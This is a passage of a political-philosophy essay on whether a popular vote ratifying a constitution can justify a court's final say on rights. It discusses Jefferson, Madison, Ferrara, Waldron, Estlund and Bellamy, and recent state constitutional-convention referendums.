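In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), which he wrote in Paris while the French were drafting a constitution, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it obvious that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and take its produce without owning it, so each generation holds the country much as a tenant holds a farm.

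Jefferson begins with debt. When a landowner dies, he argues, the land goes back to society, whose laws decide who gets it next. Those laws may make the heir pay the dead man's debts, but the dead man himself cannot. If he could, he could spend several generations' rents in his own lifetime. A whole generation likewise cannot bind the next to pay its debts, and no society stands above the two to make laws for both, so they are like two independent nations. Jefferson imagines the French under Louis XV borrowing from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", paying no interest for 19 years and promising 12.5 per cent a year for ever afterwards. He says their successors would owe nothing.

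To find out how long a debt can last, he first supposes that the members of a generation all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he looks instead for the moment when most of the adults who made a decision have died. He takes a table of ages at death from the French naturalist Buffon and supposes a country where 23,994 people are born every year and live to the ages in the table:

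- The country always has 617,703 people, and 348,417 of them are over 21.
- Each year, 10,675 people turn 21.
- Half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months.

Jefferson rounds this up to 19 years. Because his imaginary population stays the same size, new adults replace those who die, and people who had no part in the decision become a majority once more than half of the original adults have died.

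He then extends the limit from debts to constitutions. He argues that the living are masters of their own persons as well as of the land, so they may govern themselves as they please. Every constitution and law, he concludes, expires after 19 years, and enforcing it longer is "an act of force and not of right".

People now live longer, which changes the figure. Suppose a country has equal numbers of people at every age, and everyone gets the vote at 18 and dies at 80. Its voters then belong to 62 yearly age groups. Sixteen years after a referendum, those who were too young to vote in it make up 16 of the 62 groups, or 26 per cent of voters, and they reach half after 31 years. Kenyans ratified their constitution in 2010, so those who were too young to vote on it are now under 34. Kenya's population is much younger than this example's, so the share of its adults who are under 34 must be well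 above 26 per cent.

Michigan is a more extreme case. It adopted its constitution in 1963, when the voting age was 21, so nobody now under 84 can have voted on it. At the 2020 census, people aged 85 and over made up between 2 and 3 per cent of American adults. If Michigan is typical, at least 95 per cent of its adults were too young to vote in 1963 or not yet born.

Jefferson's limit is less protective than it looks, because it protects only a new majority. A woman who turned 21 the day after the vote would live under the result until she was 40, and he doesn't think this wrongs her. Until then, most of the people who made the decision are still alive, and he assumes that a majority may bind everyone else. But Waldron's complaint is one that each citizen can make individually, so anyone who shares it should be worried about this woman from the first day. It is hard to see why her position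 would become worse when newcomers pass 50 per cent.

Thomas Paine defended a similar view in *Rights of Man* (1791). Edmund Burke had argued that the English Parliament of 1688 bound the nation's descendants for ever, and Paine replied that every generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it. But Paine did not want laws to expire; he thought the living consent to an old law by not repealing it, and that this consent keeps the law in force.

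Jefferson had already rejected the argument that a power of repeal is as good as an expiry date. He wrote that this would be true only if the majority could always get its way "fairly and without impediment", and that it cannot do so under any form of government. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts them. If a law lapses unless somebody renews it, these obstacles hinder its supporters instead of its opponents.

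### Madison's reply

James Madison, who had helped to write the US Constitution two years earlier, replied in February 1790. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he calls Jefferson's idea a great one but doubts that it is compatible with "the course of human affairs". His objections to an expiry date for constitutions are practical. A government that people revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each revision might create new factions. And if the old constitution ended before people had agreed on a new one, the country would have no government.

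He also argues that if faction and bribery make it hard to repeal a bad law, as Jefferson says, they also make it hard to renew a good one. Most property rights depend on laws, so they would lapse when those laws expired, while people fought over replacements. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily on long-term projects.

Jefferson says the living receive the earth as a gift of nature. Madison argues that they also receive improvements made by the dead, and owe something for them. A war that prevents a conquest helps people who are not yet born, so it is fair for them to help pay for it, even after 19 years. His test is that the living should not owe more than they have received.

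The argument from gratitude has some force for courts, since a woman who grows up with honest judges and a free press benefits from other people's work. But she would have received the same benefits if a king had set up the court, so her debt does not depend on anyone's having voted for it. The debt may also be smaller than a defender of judicial review needs. Lever (2025), in *The Transgenerational Demos*, accepts that people who benefit from an inherited constitution may owe their predecessors gratitude, and may have a duty to preserve what those predecessors struggled to create, while recognising the limits of their ideas. Such a duty could still leave people free to change parts of what they inherited.

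Madison saw no escape from these difficulties except tacit assent, the doctrine that people agree to established laws unless they expressly dissent. He argued that Jefferson needed the doctrine too, because Jefferson let the majority bind the minority. In Madison's view, people adopted majority rule for convenience, not because it is a law of nature, and they could have required a larger proportion. In strict theory, everybody had to agree to majority rule before it could bind anybody, and a person who comes of age today never agreed to it. If her silence doesn't count as agreement, majority decisions don't bind her, and every law would need a new unanimous vote whenever somebody came of age.

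Madison's argument assumes that only agreement can justify majority rule. Waldron justifies it by the equal say it gives everyone. That reason applies to a newcomer from the day she comes of age, even if she never agreed to majority rule, because she has an equal say from then on. A court with the last word does not give her an equal say, so Madison's argument can justify the court's power over her only by treating her silence as agreement.

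### A people that outlives its members

Jefferson treats generations as if they were separate nations. Two more recent defences of old constitutions start by denying this.

Jed Rubenfeld, a legal scholar at Yale, argues in *Freedom and Time* (2001) that a people governs itself over time, by making commitments and keeping them across generations, sometimes against the wishes of the current majority. Similarly, part of a person's freedom is the ability to commit herself to a career or a marriage and live up to it over the years. Someone who always did whatever she wanted at that moment would not be leading much of a life of her own. If Rubenfeld is right, asking whether this year's voters consent to the constitution is the wrong way to find out whether they govern themselves.

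In *Sovereignty Across Generations*, the political philosopher Alessandro Ferrara (2023) argues that voters would do better to see themselves as co-authors of a constitutional project than as "the people". On the *serial* view of sovereignty, which he traces to Jefferson, Paine and Condorcet, each generation owns the constitution as a driver owns a second-hand car, and need not care how earlier owners used it. Ferrara prefers a *sequential* view, in which each generation shares sovereignty with those before and after it.

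Ferrara (2024), in *The Sequential Texture of Democracy*, says that elected institutions represent only living citizens, while a high court acts as trustee for the whole people, including its past and future members. On this view, a court that strikes down a popular law protects the will of the whole people from a small part of it.

He compares a people to a football team to explain how a vote can belong to people who did not cast it. When one player scores, the whole team wins, including those who hardly touched the ball. The comparison seems right about who may claim the victory, but it shows less about who must follow the team's tactics. A club's 1963 championship still belongs to the club, but that gives this year's players no reason to play the way the 1963 team did.

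In Ferrara's account, the court attributes to the people a commitment that they could not reasonably reject. He does not claim that later citizens have consented, either expressly or by their silence. But a citizen born later could reply to him, as she could to Freeman's appeal to hypothetical choice, that she might just as reasonably have accepted a legislature with the last word.

Ferrara nevertheless insists that a real founding matters. He imagines an enlightened despot who issues a just constitution and then, with help from AI-assisted techniques and dishonest historians, persuades later generations that it came from a body of citizens. Ferrara would hesitate to call the result a legitimate constitutional democracy, simply because the story of its founding is false. Michelman (2024), in *Political liberalism, dualist democracy and the call to constituent power*, asks why it should matter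 who set up a regime that is fully democratic today and otherwise morally in order. The citizens in Ferrara's example have certainly been wronged, since somebody has lied to them. But they seem to have as much say as the younger citizens of a country with the same laws and a true story about its founding.

Ferrara's main worry about the serial view is instability. He imagines six successive generations that each overhaul the constitution, such as by replacing a president with a parliamentary government or two legislative chambers with one. He thinks such a country would hardly have a constitution, and that nothing political would make it one people over time. Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, replies that this might be a bad way to run a country without being illegitimate. The changes would be expensive and would discourage investment, but each generation would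 be entitled to make its own. A people could also spend six generations stuck with an inefficient and unfair system that an unwise first generation chose. He adds that written constitutions last less than 20 years on average but still rank above ordinary laws while in force.

Gosseries sides with the living for two reasons. The first is that a decision-maker's latest word normally replaces earlier ones. If a patient changes her written instructions about medical treatment while she is still lucid, doctors should follow the new version. The second is that power over decisions should go to the people they affect, and he assumes that the dead are no longer affected in any significant way.

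The first reason is a serious problem for Rubenfeld and Ferrara because it applies even if a people does persist through time. The patient may replace her old instructions precisely because she is the same person who gave them. Likewise, if the people who ratified a constitution and the people who now want to change it are one people, that explains why the old commitment is *theirs*, but not why it should defeat their new one. Rubenfeld can reply that a commitment one may drop at any moment is not much of a commitment. That is true, but nobody says that people who leave a career or marriage after long thought have lost control of their lives.

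Sequential sovereignty also seems to favour the founders. Pellegrino (2025), in *Sovereignty Across Generations*, an article with the same main title as Ferrara's book, points out that the founders may write the rules from scratch, provided they are reasonable, whereas later generations have to fit in with the founders' project. Ferrara allows that a later generation's departure from that project can become the will of the people if subsequent generations accept it. But that generation, unlike the founders, has to act without knowing whether its decision is legitimate.

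Habermas made a similar complaint to Rawls. According to Pellegrino, Rawls answered that citizens under a just constitution can be fully self-governing without founding a new one, as long as they understand and endorse the one they have and revise it as circumstances change. This is sensible, but it depends on citizens being able to revise the constitution.

Even if generations share sovereignty, as Ferrara argues, Lever doubts that anything follows about judges. Generations overlap, she says, and the people whom a ruling first affects are alive now. She sees no reason why shared sovereignty would make judicial review compulsory rather than just permissible. Ferrara himself says that the trustee is traditionally a court but need not be one. Lever mentions a 2021 order in which the German Constitutional Court required the legislature to amend its climate law because lax emission standards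 shifted unfair burdens onto future people. In her view, the order rests on an ordinary duty of justice, which people would have whether or not they shared sovereignty with their descendants.

Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, argues that representatives can sometimes be democratically legitimate even if nobody has authorised them. That would help a court that claims to speak for the unborn, who cannot authorise anybody, but not the ratification reply, which depends on authorisation.

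### What silence proves

A defender can return to Paine's suggestion and appeal only to the consent of today's citizens. They have the power to amend their constitution, and if they have not used it to overturn a ruling or to limit the court, perhaps they accept both the ruling and the court's power.

But as Waldron points out, entrenchment makes the court's reading the default. If a citizen asks why the rules favour that reading, the only answer is that the judges decided the matter that way, but she was questioning their right to decide it. Waldron adds that a milder form of the problem exists even where a bill of rights is an ordinary statute, as in Britain or New Zealand, because its prestige makes it harder to amend than other statutes.

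Suppose a court strikes down a limit on election spending in a country of 100 voters. Sixty of them want to restore the limit by amending the constitution, and 40 support the ruling.

| Share of votes needed to amend | Result with 60 in favour | Supporters of the ruling who would have to change sides |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | The amendment passes | None |
| Two-thirds | It fails by 7 votes | 7 of the 40 |
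| Three-quarters | It fails by 15 votes | 15 of the 40 |

Under the two-thirds rule, every vote to keep the ruling cancels two votes to overturn it. If 60 voters out of 100 want to overturn it, they need to persuade at least 7 of the other 40, who can keep the ruling without persuading anybody. So the ruling's survival shows only that no more than 66 of the 100 want to overturn it.

Suppose that one judge had voted the other way and the court had upheld the limit. The same 60 voters would have what they wanted, and the other 40 would need 27 more votes to pass an amendment. The law would be the opposite even though the citizens' opinions were the same. This violates neutrality, one of May's conditions for majority decision, so the absence of an amendment is better evidence of how the court ruled than of what the citizens think.

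A lower threshold would make silence better evidence of consent, though still weak. Jefferson's other obstacles would remain, since a legislature may be too busy or too divided to put the question to a vote. If nobody has asked the citizens, it is hard to know what their silence means.

### Asking again

Some American states regularly ask voters whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. Article XII of the Michigan constitution requires this vote every 16 years. New York holds one every 20 years and Alaska every 10. No American government has come closer to Jefferson's proposal, though in these states the old constitution stays in force if voters say no.

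Voters asked whether to call a constitutional convention nearly always say no. New Yorkers rejected one in 2017, as Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down* reported, and their last convention met in 1967. Alaskans rejected one in 2022, as did voters in Missouri and New Hampshire, according to the Associated Press' *Alaska voters reject constitutional convention*. Michigan's voters refused in 1978, 1994 and 2010. The Arab American News' *Two statewide proposals head to Michigan’s November ballot* (2026) reports that 66.6 per cent voted against in 2010. They refused again on 3 November 2026. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reported 75.6 per cent against with 16 per cent of the votes counted.

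These votes are better evidence than silence. Living citizens had a chance to reopen their constitution and declined by a wide margin, though a simple majority would have been enough to call the Michigan convention. A 30-year-old in Michigan has now had a chance to vote on whether to hold one.

But the ballot question was very general. CBS News' *Michigan Proposal 1 asks whether voters want a state constitutional convention* (2026) gives the wording, which proposes that elected delegates draft "a general revision of the State Constitution" for voters to approve or reject. A voter who wanted only to limit the judges' power would have had to put the rest of the constitution at risk, so she could have voted no without endorsing judicial review. She might also have objected to the estimated cost of $10.2 million, seen no pressing need for a new constitution, or feared what lobbyists would do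 at a convention. In New York, unions, environmental groups and Planned Parenthood all warned that wealthy interests could use a convention to weaken existing rights.

Alaska's vote was more relevant to judicial review. Some supporters of a convention hoped to change how the state chooses its judges, or to restrict abortion, after failing to get either proposal through the legislature. Yet many Alaskans were thinking about residents' annual payment from the state's oil fund, and one opposition group reported raising more than $4.5 million, so it would be a mistake to read the result as a verdict on the courts.

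Younger voters may be more open to a convention. A poll of likely voters in Michigan on 1 October found 51 per cent against a convention and 26 per cent in favour, but support was highest, at 45 per cent, among those aged 18 to 29, according to CBS News' *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1*. One poll can't establish much about a single age group, but if the difference is real, the people who will live longest under the constitution are the most likely to want a convention. The timing doesn't help them either, because the question comes up only at midterm elections, when fewer people vote than in presidential years, according to Michigan Public's *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan* (2026).

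To renew a court's authority, a vote would have to be about judicial review itself and offer a specific alternative, so that voters knew what they would get if they rejected the court's authority. The ballot could ask whether the court's decisions on rights should be final or whether the legislature should be able to override them by an ordinary vote. The legal text of both options would be ready in advance, and whichever got more votes would take effect. In Michigan, by contrast, reformers must win the vote for a convention, then the election of 148 delegates, and then the vote on whatever the delegates write, while supporters of the existing constitution need to win only one of these votes.

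Such a vote would avoid most of Madison's objections. One of the two options would always be in force, so there would be no gap between constitutions, and property laws would not expire. The vote might still stir up factions, and a fixed date could fall just after a terrorist attack, when people are least inclined to protect suspects' rights.

A regular renewal vote would not give every citizen a say at once. If it took place every 20 years, someone who turned 18 the day after one vote would be nearly 38 before the next. In the imaginary country where everyone votes from 18 to 80, almost a third of voters would have had no say by the time of each renewal, though they would know when their turn was coming. Once a country had held such a vote, the court's authority would rest on the latest result, so its defenders would no longer need to rely on an earlier generation's decision.

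### Inherited legislatures

All this can seem unfair to courts, because if inheritance alone made an institution illegitimate, legislatures would be illegitimate too. No living Briton voted to create the House of Commons, and nearly everyone in Michigan inherited both the state's legislature and its constitution from a 1963 vote. As Holmes argued, people need some procedure before they can decide anything, so every generation must begin with one it did not choose.

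Voters who inherit a reasonably fair legislature have an equal say in the next decision about rights, even though earlier generations chose the procedure. They elect the legislature's members every few years, and a new majority can repeal what an old one enacted. In Britain, it can also change the electoral system by ordinary statute. Voters who inherit a court with the last word do not have that equal say, and they can't easily get it where the constitution is hard to amend.

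Some inherited legislatures fail this test. Wyoming and California have equal votes in the US Senate, and the Constitution bars any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote without its consent. A Californian born in 2000 has much the same complaint about the Senate as Waldron has about the Court, and the election of senators answers only part of it.

So ease of change matters, but a court that a bare majority could abolish after any unpopular ruling would offer little protection to people whom that majority dislikes. Gosseries thinks the living may also have good reason to follow the amendment rules they inherit for the sake of stability, even though the dead have no authority over them. But stability is an equally good reason to follow rules that nobody ratified. For a citizen born after the referendum, the original vote matters less than her chances of changing its result. She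 has more reason to accept a court that nobody voted for but that a simple majority could reform at the next election than one that nine-tenths of her grandparents' generation approved but that 60 per cent of her own cannot change.

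## What can be said to citizens who reasonably opposed the choice?

Some citizens voted against the court and lost. According to the sixth premise of the ratification reply, the choice gives them good reason to accept the court's authority too.

Suppose a country has 100 voters, and its legislature has always had the last word on rights. After a long debate, the voters decide 55 to 45 to give it to a court. Nora is one of the 45. She cares about rights and has listened to the other side, but she thinks elected legislators should settle disputes about what rights require. A few years later, the legislature bans advertisements for online gambling, with the support of Nora and 69 other voters. The court strikes the ban down as a violation of free speech.

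### One equal vote

If Nora complains about the referendum, a defender of the court has a good answer. Her vote counted as much as anyone else's, and her side would have won if six of the 55 had agreed with it. *The Core of an Unqualified Case for Judicial Review* (Kaufman and Runnels 2016) quotes Waldron's demand that procedures respect "the right to have one's voice counted". The referendum respected that right on the question of who should decide.

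The defender can't say the same about the ruling on gambling advertisements, because Nora had no vote in it. If the court decides forty such cases in her lifetime, she will have had an equal say in the ratification vote but no say in any of the forty rulings.

A defender could tell a citizen who voted against judicial review that the 55 who voted for it gave up as much as she did. This matters because a vote that took the last word away from only the 45 who opposed it would have been an outrage. But the judges are citizens too, and they now have a say on questions of rights that other citizens lack.

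Equal treatment sometimes carries over from one decision to the next. Ten people who share a house can't agree on who gets the best bedroom, so they vote six to four to draw lots. Lena, who wanted to bid for the room, loses the vote and then the draw. She has little to complain about, because she had an equal vote on the method and an equal chance under it. But if the six had voted to let Tom hand out the rooms, Lena's equal vote on the method would not have given her an equal part in his decision, and Nora's position is more like Lena's in this second case.

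Someone who voted for the court and then lost a case there would be easier to answer than someone who opposed it, because she had agreed to the arrangement. The ratification reply is a form of consensualism, Kaufman's term in *Consensualism, Voluntarism, and Democratic Authority* for the view that political institutions get their authority from the people's consent.

But Nora did not consent. The people consented only in the sense that 55 of them did, so their consent binds her only if a majority may consent on her behalf. John Locke, whom Kaufman discusses, held that free, equal and independent persons come under political power only by their own agreement. The defender therefore needs a different argument for the 45 than for the 55. He must tell Nora that a majority vote was a fair way to decide who should have the last word, and she may disagree.

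### Voting on how to vote

Nora might say that such a basic change needed the support of two-thirds of the voters. Suppose the country had held an earlier vote on the threshold, in which 52 people said that a simple majority was enough and 48 said it was not. The 48 could have replied that this earlier vote also needed two-thirds, and a vote on that question would have been open to the same complaint. People need a procedure to choose between procedures, and if they disagree about which one to use, they may well disagree about how to choose it. This creates a regress, in which each answer depends on another of the same kind.

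Waldron thinks people cannot avoid the question of procedure just because they disagree about it. *Friend or Foe?* (Mac Amhlaigh 2020) reports his view that fairness, voice and participation favour majority decision for choosing a procedure too. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber 2002) examines a passage of *Law and Disagreement* where Waldron argues this more fully. The political theorist Charles Beitz had argued that equal respect depends partly on what decisions do to people, so an account that looks only at voting is too narrow. Waldron replies that people disagree about which outcomes are respectful, so a procedure designed to secure respectful outcomes would build in one side's view and fail to respect the others. The only idea of respect they can all use is the narrow one of giving each person's view equal weight. He suspects that only majority decision fits that idea, though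 he doubts he can prove it.

If this argument works, it partly helps the defender. Nora lost the referendum under the procedure Waldron recommends, so she couldn't say that the 55 had no right to decide.

### Is majority rule neutral?

Eisgruber, a constitutional scholar, calls Waldron's argument a non sequitur. He agrees that every procedure favours some controversial view of equal respect, but thinks this includes majority rule.

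Six friends are about to split a restaurant bill equally, but one of them only had soup and thinks they should each pay for what they ate. Both methods treat the friends as equals in some sense, so nobody can defend the equal split by saying that it doesn't take a side. Similarly, one of the 55 might say that respecting Nora means protecting her freedoms from a bare majority, and deciding by majority vote already takes a position on that. May's conditions for majority decision require neutrality only between the options on the ballot.

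In *Waldron on Democracy*, Waldron accepts that nobody thinks a group may impose a decision on others simply because it has more members. He thinks majority decision makes moral sense only under certain conditions, most obviously free speech and freedom of association.

Eisgruber points out that Waldron admits later in *Law and Disagreement* that majority rule is not neutral between rival views of democratic procedure. Waldron concludes that people choosing a procedure are in a "legitimacy-free zone", where they have to consider what they can get away with. Eisgruber finds this conclusion depressing and unnecessary. Even if no answer is neutral, one may be better than the others, and people can argue for it on its merits while knowing that others will disagree.

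He seems right. If so, Waldron can't rule out the other side's view on the ground that people reasonably reject it, since people reasonably reject Waldron's view too. He can still argue that an equal vote is the best response to disagreement, because it respects each person's capacity to think about justice.

### Estlund's dilemma

The philosopher David Estlund thinks the difficulty goes further, and that Waldron's premises may leave no government legitimate at all. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, attributes three claims to him:

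1. Political power is illegitimate unless it has a basis that is beyond reasonable objection.
2. No view of what fairness, justice or legitimacy requires is beyond reasonable objection.
3. A fair majoritarian process, with deliberation, can give political decisions authority.

The first two together imply philosophical anarchism, the view that no claim to political authority is legitimate, which contradicts the third. Waldron never states either of the first two in these words, but Estlund thinks Waldron's case against courts relies on them.

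Estlund calls an objection "reasonable" if it has enough moral weight to veto a claim to authority. Some objections clearly lack that weight. A man might reject a law because it gives too much power to the fairies, or reject every law that doesn't make him king. Estlund argues that anyone who thinks some government could be legitimate must also deny a veto to some people who are neither crazy nor vicious. If only crazy or vicious objections were dismissed, majority rule would fail as well, because some sane and decent people object to it.

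As a solution, Waldron proposed separating a citizen's duty to obey from the state's permission to use force when he and Estlund discussed the book at a conference in 1999. Nora would have a duty to obey only if the arrangement could be justified to her, but the state could enforce democratic decisions either way. Estlund answers that if force needs no justification to the people it is used on, the state could have enforced the best laws from the start, whatever people thought of them, with no need for majority rule. He thinks the demand for justification rests on the idea that nobody is anyone else's boss, and that this idea limits force as much as it limits duties. Waldron's proposal would also be a poor answer to Nora, because she asked why she should accept the ruling and the proposal addresses only whether officials may carry it out.

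Estlund would rather give up the second claim. Waldron could say that disagreement is wide but does not extend to the principle of deciding by a fair democratic process. Estlund suspects that Waldron resists this because a court of experts might claim the right to enforce the one correct view of democratic procedure, if there were one. But a citizen can accept the principle and still reasonably doubt that judges would apply it better than a majority would. So Nora could have a sound objection to the court even if her objection to the referendum fails.

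Another response is to weaken the first claim. Perhaps a citizen who loses needs only a good reason to accept how people reached the decision, which she can have even if she also has a reasonable objection. Estlund mentions this possibility, though he thinks Waldron's main argument relies on the stricter test. The weaker test is more plausible, since hardly any real decision would pass the stricter one. But it helps both sides, because if majority rule can be legitimate despite reasonable objections, a court might be too.

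### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund's second criticism is that fairness cannot explain why anyone prefers voting to chance. A coin toss between the court and the legislature would have treated all 100 voters alike, yet nobody, including Waldron, thinks this is a good way to make political decisions.

Waldron's answer is that majority rule gives people the greatest chance of deciding the result that they can all have equally. Estlund gives a formula for checking this, which is simplest with an odd number of voters. Suppose there are 101, each as likely to vote one way as the other:

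- Under majority rule, Nora's vote decides the result if the other 100 split evenly, which has a chance of about 8 per cent.
- If the country draws one ballot at random and follows it, the chance that it is hers is 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent.
- If the country tosses a coin, nobody's vote has any chance of deciding the result.

Estlund accepts the mathematics but asks why a larger equal chance should matter if we care only about fairness. The measure also favours small bodies. With nine voters, each has a 27 per cent chance of deciding the result, yet Waldron admires large and diverse assemblies.

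This matters for Nora because strong judicial review resembles the coin in one way. All citizens who are not judges have the same chance of deciding whether the ban on gambling advertisements stands, which is zero. So she needs to complain about more than inequality among ordinary citizens. She can object that she wants some influence, not just as little as her neighbours have. She can also object that judges subject her to other people's opinions about gambling, which a coin would not do. Estlund's idea that nobody is anyone else's boss supports this second complaint fairly well.

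Estlund's own explanation is that people trust a large assembly that debates before it votes because they expect it to decide more wisely than a coin flip would. They can believe this without agreeing on what justice is, just as scientists can have reasons to trust a method before they know its results. If he is right, the long debate before the referendum gave Nora a little more reason to accept its result, though a majority of 55 is weak evidence that she was wrong.

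Estlund doesn't think this approach has to lead to rule by experts, and so favour the court, because people may reasonably doubt the moral expertise of any elite while trusting a large, varied and deliberating majority. Waldron would say that people reasonably disagree about that too. They probably do, but the same can be said about every position in the debate, including Waldron's.

### Does the appeal to disagreement defeat itself?

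The legal theorist Mac Amhlaigh put this problem to political constitutionalists, such as Waldron and the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who hold that legislatures should have the final say on rights. As Bellamy summarizes the charge, they must think disagreement goes "all the way down", which leaves them no basis for preferring political procedures to legal ones. In *Turtles all the way down?*, Bellamy (2016) answers the charge.

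Bellamy says that only politics is fundamental. He takes this idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that the first political question is how to secure order, safety and the conditions of cooperation. For Williams, a state also has to justify its power to each person it governs, since otherwise it is just some people terrorising others. Bellamy argues that a process can meet this demand by recognising the disagreements that make politics necessary. He thinks that courts need a political basis too, and that party elections and parliamentary debate have certain advantages over them by this standard.

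He also has a practical answer to the regress. In an earlier book, which Mac Amhlaigh quotes, he says that people have to begin somewhere, with the system they already have or whatever they can cobble together. They should keep their procedures open to change, because they are always "building the ship at sea". On this view, the first procedure need not be beyond dispute, provided that people can use it to replace itself. This answer is sensible, and it suggests that Nora should ask how easily she and others can reopen the referendum question, more than whether 55 votes were enough.

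Mac Amhlaigh objects that Bellamy and Waldron have assumed a moral answer to one of the questions on which citizens disagree. Bellamy calls legislative decision-making neutral, and says at one point that justice can be realised only through public deliberation in which each person has an equal say. Someone who thinks a fair hearing before a judge can also realise justice would reject both statements.

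He offers what he calls a partial defence of legislative supremacy. A system of government that provides security and welfare reasonably well and fairly deserves a presumption in its favour, whether a legislature or a court has the last word. Borrowing from the philosopher David Copp, he compares such a system to a leaky boat at sea, which is better than no boat. People who want to change the system must show that their alternative would settle disagreements more fairly and that moving to it would not do too much moral harm. He thinks this would be difficult, perhaps impossible, because people will disagree about the alternative too.

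The partial defence gives Nora a reason to put up with the court. But before the referendum, the presumption was on her side, because her country had a working system in which the legislature had the last word. Once the court is established, the presumption moves to the court, even though her arguments are as good as they were before. The defence would also support the court if a general had set it up decades earlier and it now worked reasonably well. It therefore explains why she shouldn't wreck a decent system, but it makes little use of the fact that 55 people voted for the court.

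Neither side wins this exchange outright. An argument that forbids relying on disputed claims defeats itself, because that prohibition is also disputed. But someone can hold that equal votes are the fairest response to disagreement without claiming that everyone accepts that view. Bellamy's claim that elections have certain advantages is of this kind, and it is easier to defend than the claim that they are neutral. It may also establish less than he wants, since an institution can lack some advantages and still be legitimate.

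### Nobody voted for Parliament either

A defender of the court may object that before the referendum, Nora was content to live under a legislature with the last word on rights, though no one had ever put that arrangement to a vote. British voters never ratified Parliament's supremacy either. If legislative supremacy can be legitimate without popular ratification, the defender asks, why should judicial review need it, and why aren't 55 votes more than enough?

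This parity argument is worth taking seriously, partly because it draws attention to dissenters on the other side. Sam, who voted for the court, had wanted one all his life. Until the referendum, he lived under an arrangement he reasonably opposed, and nobody had asked him about it.

Eisgruber makes a related argument about how existing legislatures work. Waldron complains that judicial review does not give every citizen a voice and a vote in the final decision, but Congress doesn't either. When Eisgruber was writing, it had 535 members in a country of more than 260 million people, and most citizens had no realistic hope of joining it. Eisgruber says that if Waldron's complaint were decisive, Congress would be illegitimate too.

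Eisgruber answers the obvious reply, that voters can remove members of Congress, by distinguishing "the voters" from "the people". He regards voting as a kind of office with its own incentives. Voters choose among a few candidates, in secret and without giving reasons, and unlike jurors they may vote for whatever benefits them. Legislators who depend on voters may therefore sometimes represent the people's moral views poorly. Federal judges, whom politicians choose partly for their opinions and who then serve for life, might represent those views better on some questions. Whether they do is a practical matter, and Eisgruber claims only that the fact that citizens don't vote in court doesn't settle it.

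The best reply to the parity argument is that a procedure needs less authorisation if it treats citizens equally each time they use it. The friends in the restaurant can split the bill equally without first voting to do so. If one of them announces that Tom will decide what each person pays, they will want to know who agreed to that. Tom may be very fair, but his judgement will count for more than theirs, and that needs more justification than an equal split does.

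Nora's equal vote is not renewed under the court as Sam's was at each election under the legislature. This difference remains despite Eisgruber's point about Congress, because electing the people who decide gives citizens more of a say than having no vote on who decides.

Still, the reply shows only that legislatures need less authorisation, not that they need none. The friend who had soup can object even to an equal split. Real legislatures also fall short of giving citizens an equal say. In 2024 the Labour Party won nearly two-thirds of the seats in the House of Commons with about a third of the votes. The further a legislature falls short, the stronger the case for asking citizens to approve it too.

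### How many votes should it take?

If giving a court the final say requires more authorisation than leaving it with a legislature, 55 votes out of 100 may not be enough. Under stricter rules, the vote would have had a different result.

| Votes needed to adopt the court | Result at 55 to 45 | What the rule offers Nora | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (simple majority) | The court wins | A vote equal to everyone else's | The 45, who lose their say on later questions of rights |
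| 67 (two-thirds) | The court falls 12 votes short | A better chance of keeping the legislature's last word | The 55, who lose to a smaller group |
| 100 (unanimity) | The court falls 45 votes short | A veto | Up to 99 people, whom one person can stop |

A simple majority gives Nora the least protection, but it gives her vote and Sam's equal weight. If she would have asked Sam to accept a defeat by 55 to 45, she has some reason to accept one herself.

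A two-thirds rule would probably have made the 55 bargain. To win twelve more votes, they might have offered a shorter list of rights, or a power for the legislature to override the court. Nora could then have influenced the arrangement even if she still voted against it. *Political Constitutionalism and the Question of Constitution‐Making* argues that political constitutionalists overlook what constitution-making may add because they conceive of politics too narrowly. It recalls Hannah Arendt's observation that many written constitutions grew out of a revolutionary tradition that prized political participation. A citizen who has helped to write the terms has a better reason to live with them than one who has only voted on them.

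But if the court wins by 70 to 30 and Nora is one of the 30, she has no more say in its later decisions than she would have had after a vote of 55 to 45. The larger majority shows only that fewer people share her complaint.

A two-thirds rule also protects whatever arrangement exists, so it would work against Nora if the vote were on taking the last word away from an established court. Kaufman and Runnels report that critics of judicial review object that supermajority provisions disrespect citizens who want the laws those provisions block, which is much the same objection they make to courts.

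Unanimity comes closest to what Locke asked for. If all 100 voters agreed to the court, its defender could tell anyone who lost there that she had consented to it, at least until she changed her mind or someone new came of age. But a real country would almost never vote unanimously. One stubborn voter could hold out for a favour. The other 99 would then have to go on living under a legislature that they had not unanimously chosen either, so giving each citizen a veto would answer Nora but ignore Sam.

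The reply to the parity argument suggests that giving up an equal say on rights should require a larger majority than taking it back. A country could, for example, require two-thirds of its voters for the first and a simple majority for the second. This favours legislatures, as Sam might object, but an arrangement that gives citizens an equal say each time needs less authorisation. Many constitutions do the reverse, like the co-operative that gave Maria a power by simple majority but needed three-quarters of its members to take it back.

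## What have real popular votes on rights and courts authorised?

The ratification reply starts from the factual claim that citizens chose to give a court the final decision on disputed questions of rights. In Nora's imaginary country, they did so in a vote on that question alone. Real countries hardly ever hold such a vote. Switzerland held a similar one in 1939, and voters rejected the proposal.

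### A vote about the court itself

In the 1930s, Swiss citizens could force a referendum on most federal laws, but parliament could prevent one by declaring a measure urgent. It did so about 90 times in the crisis years after 1931, according to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums. Some of these measures restricted basic freedoms. No court could stop them, because people could complain to the Federal Supreme Court that a canton had violated their constitutional rights, but not that a federal law had. Kölz (2004) explains that the founders of this system wanted to make the cantons, especially the conservative ones, follow the liberal ideas of the federal constitution.

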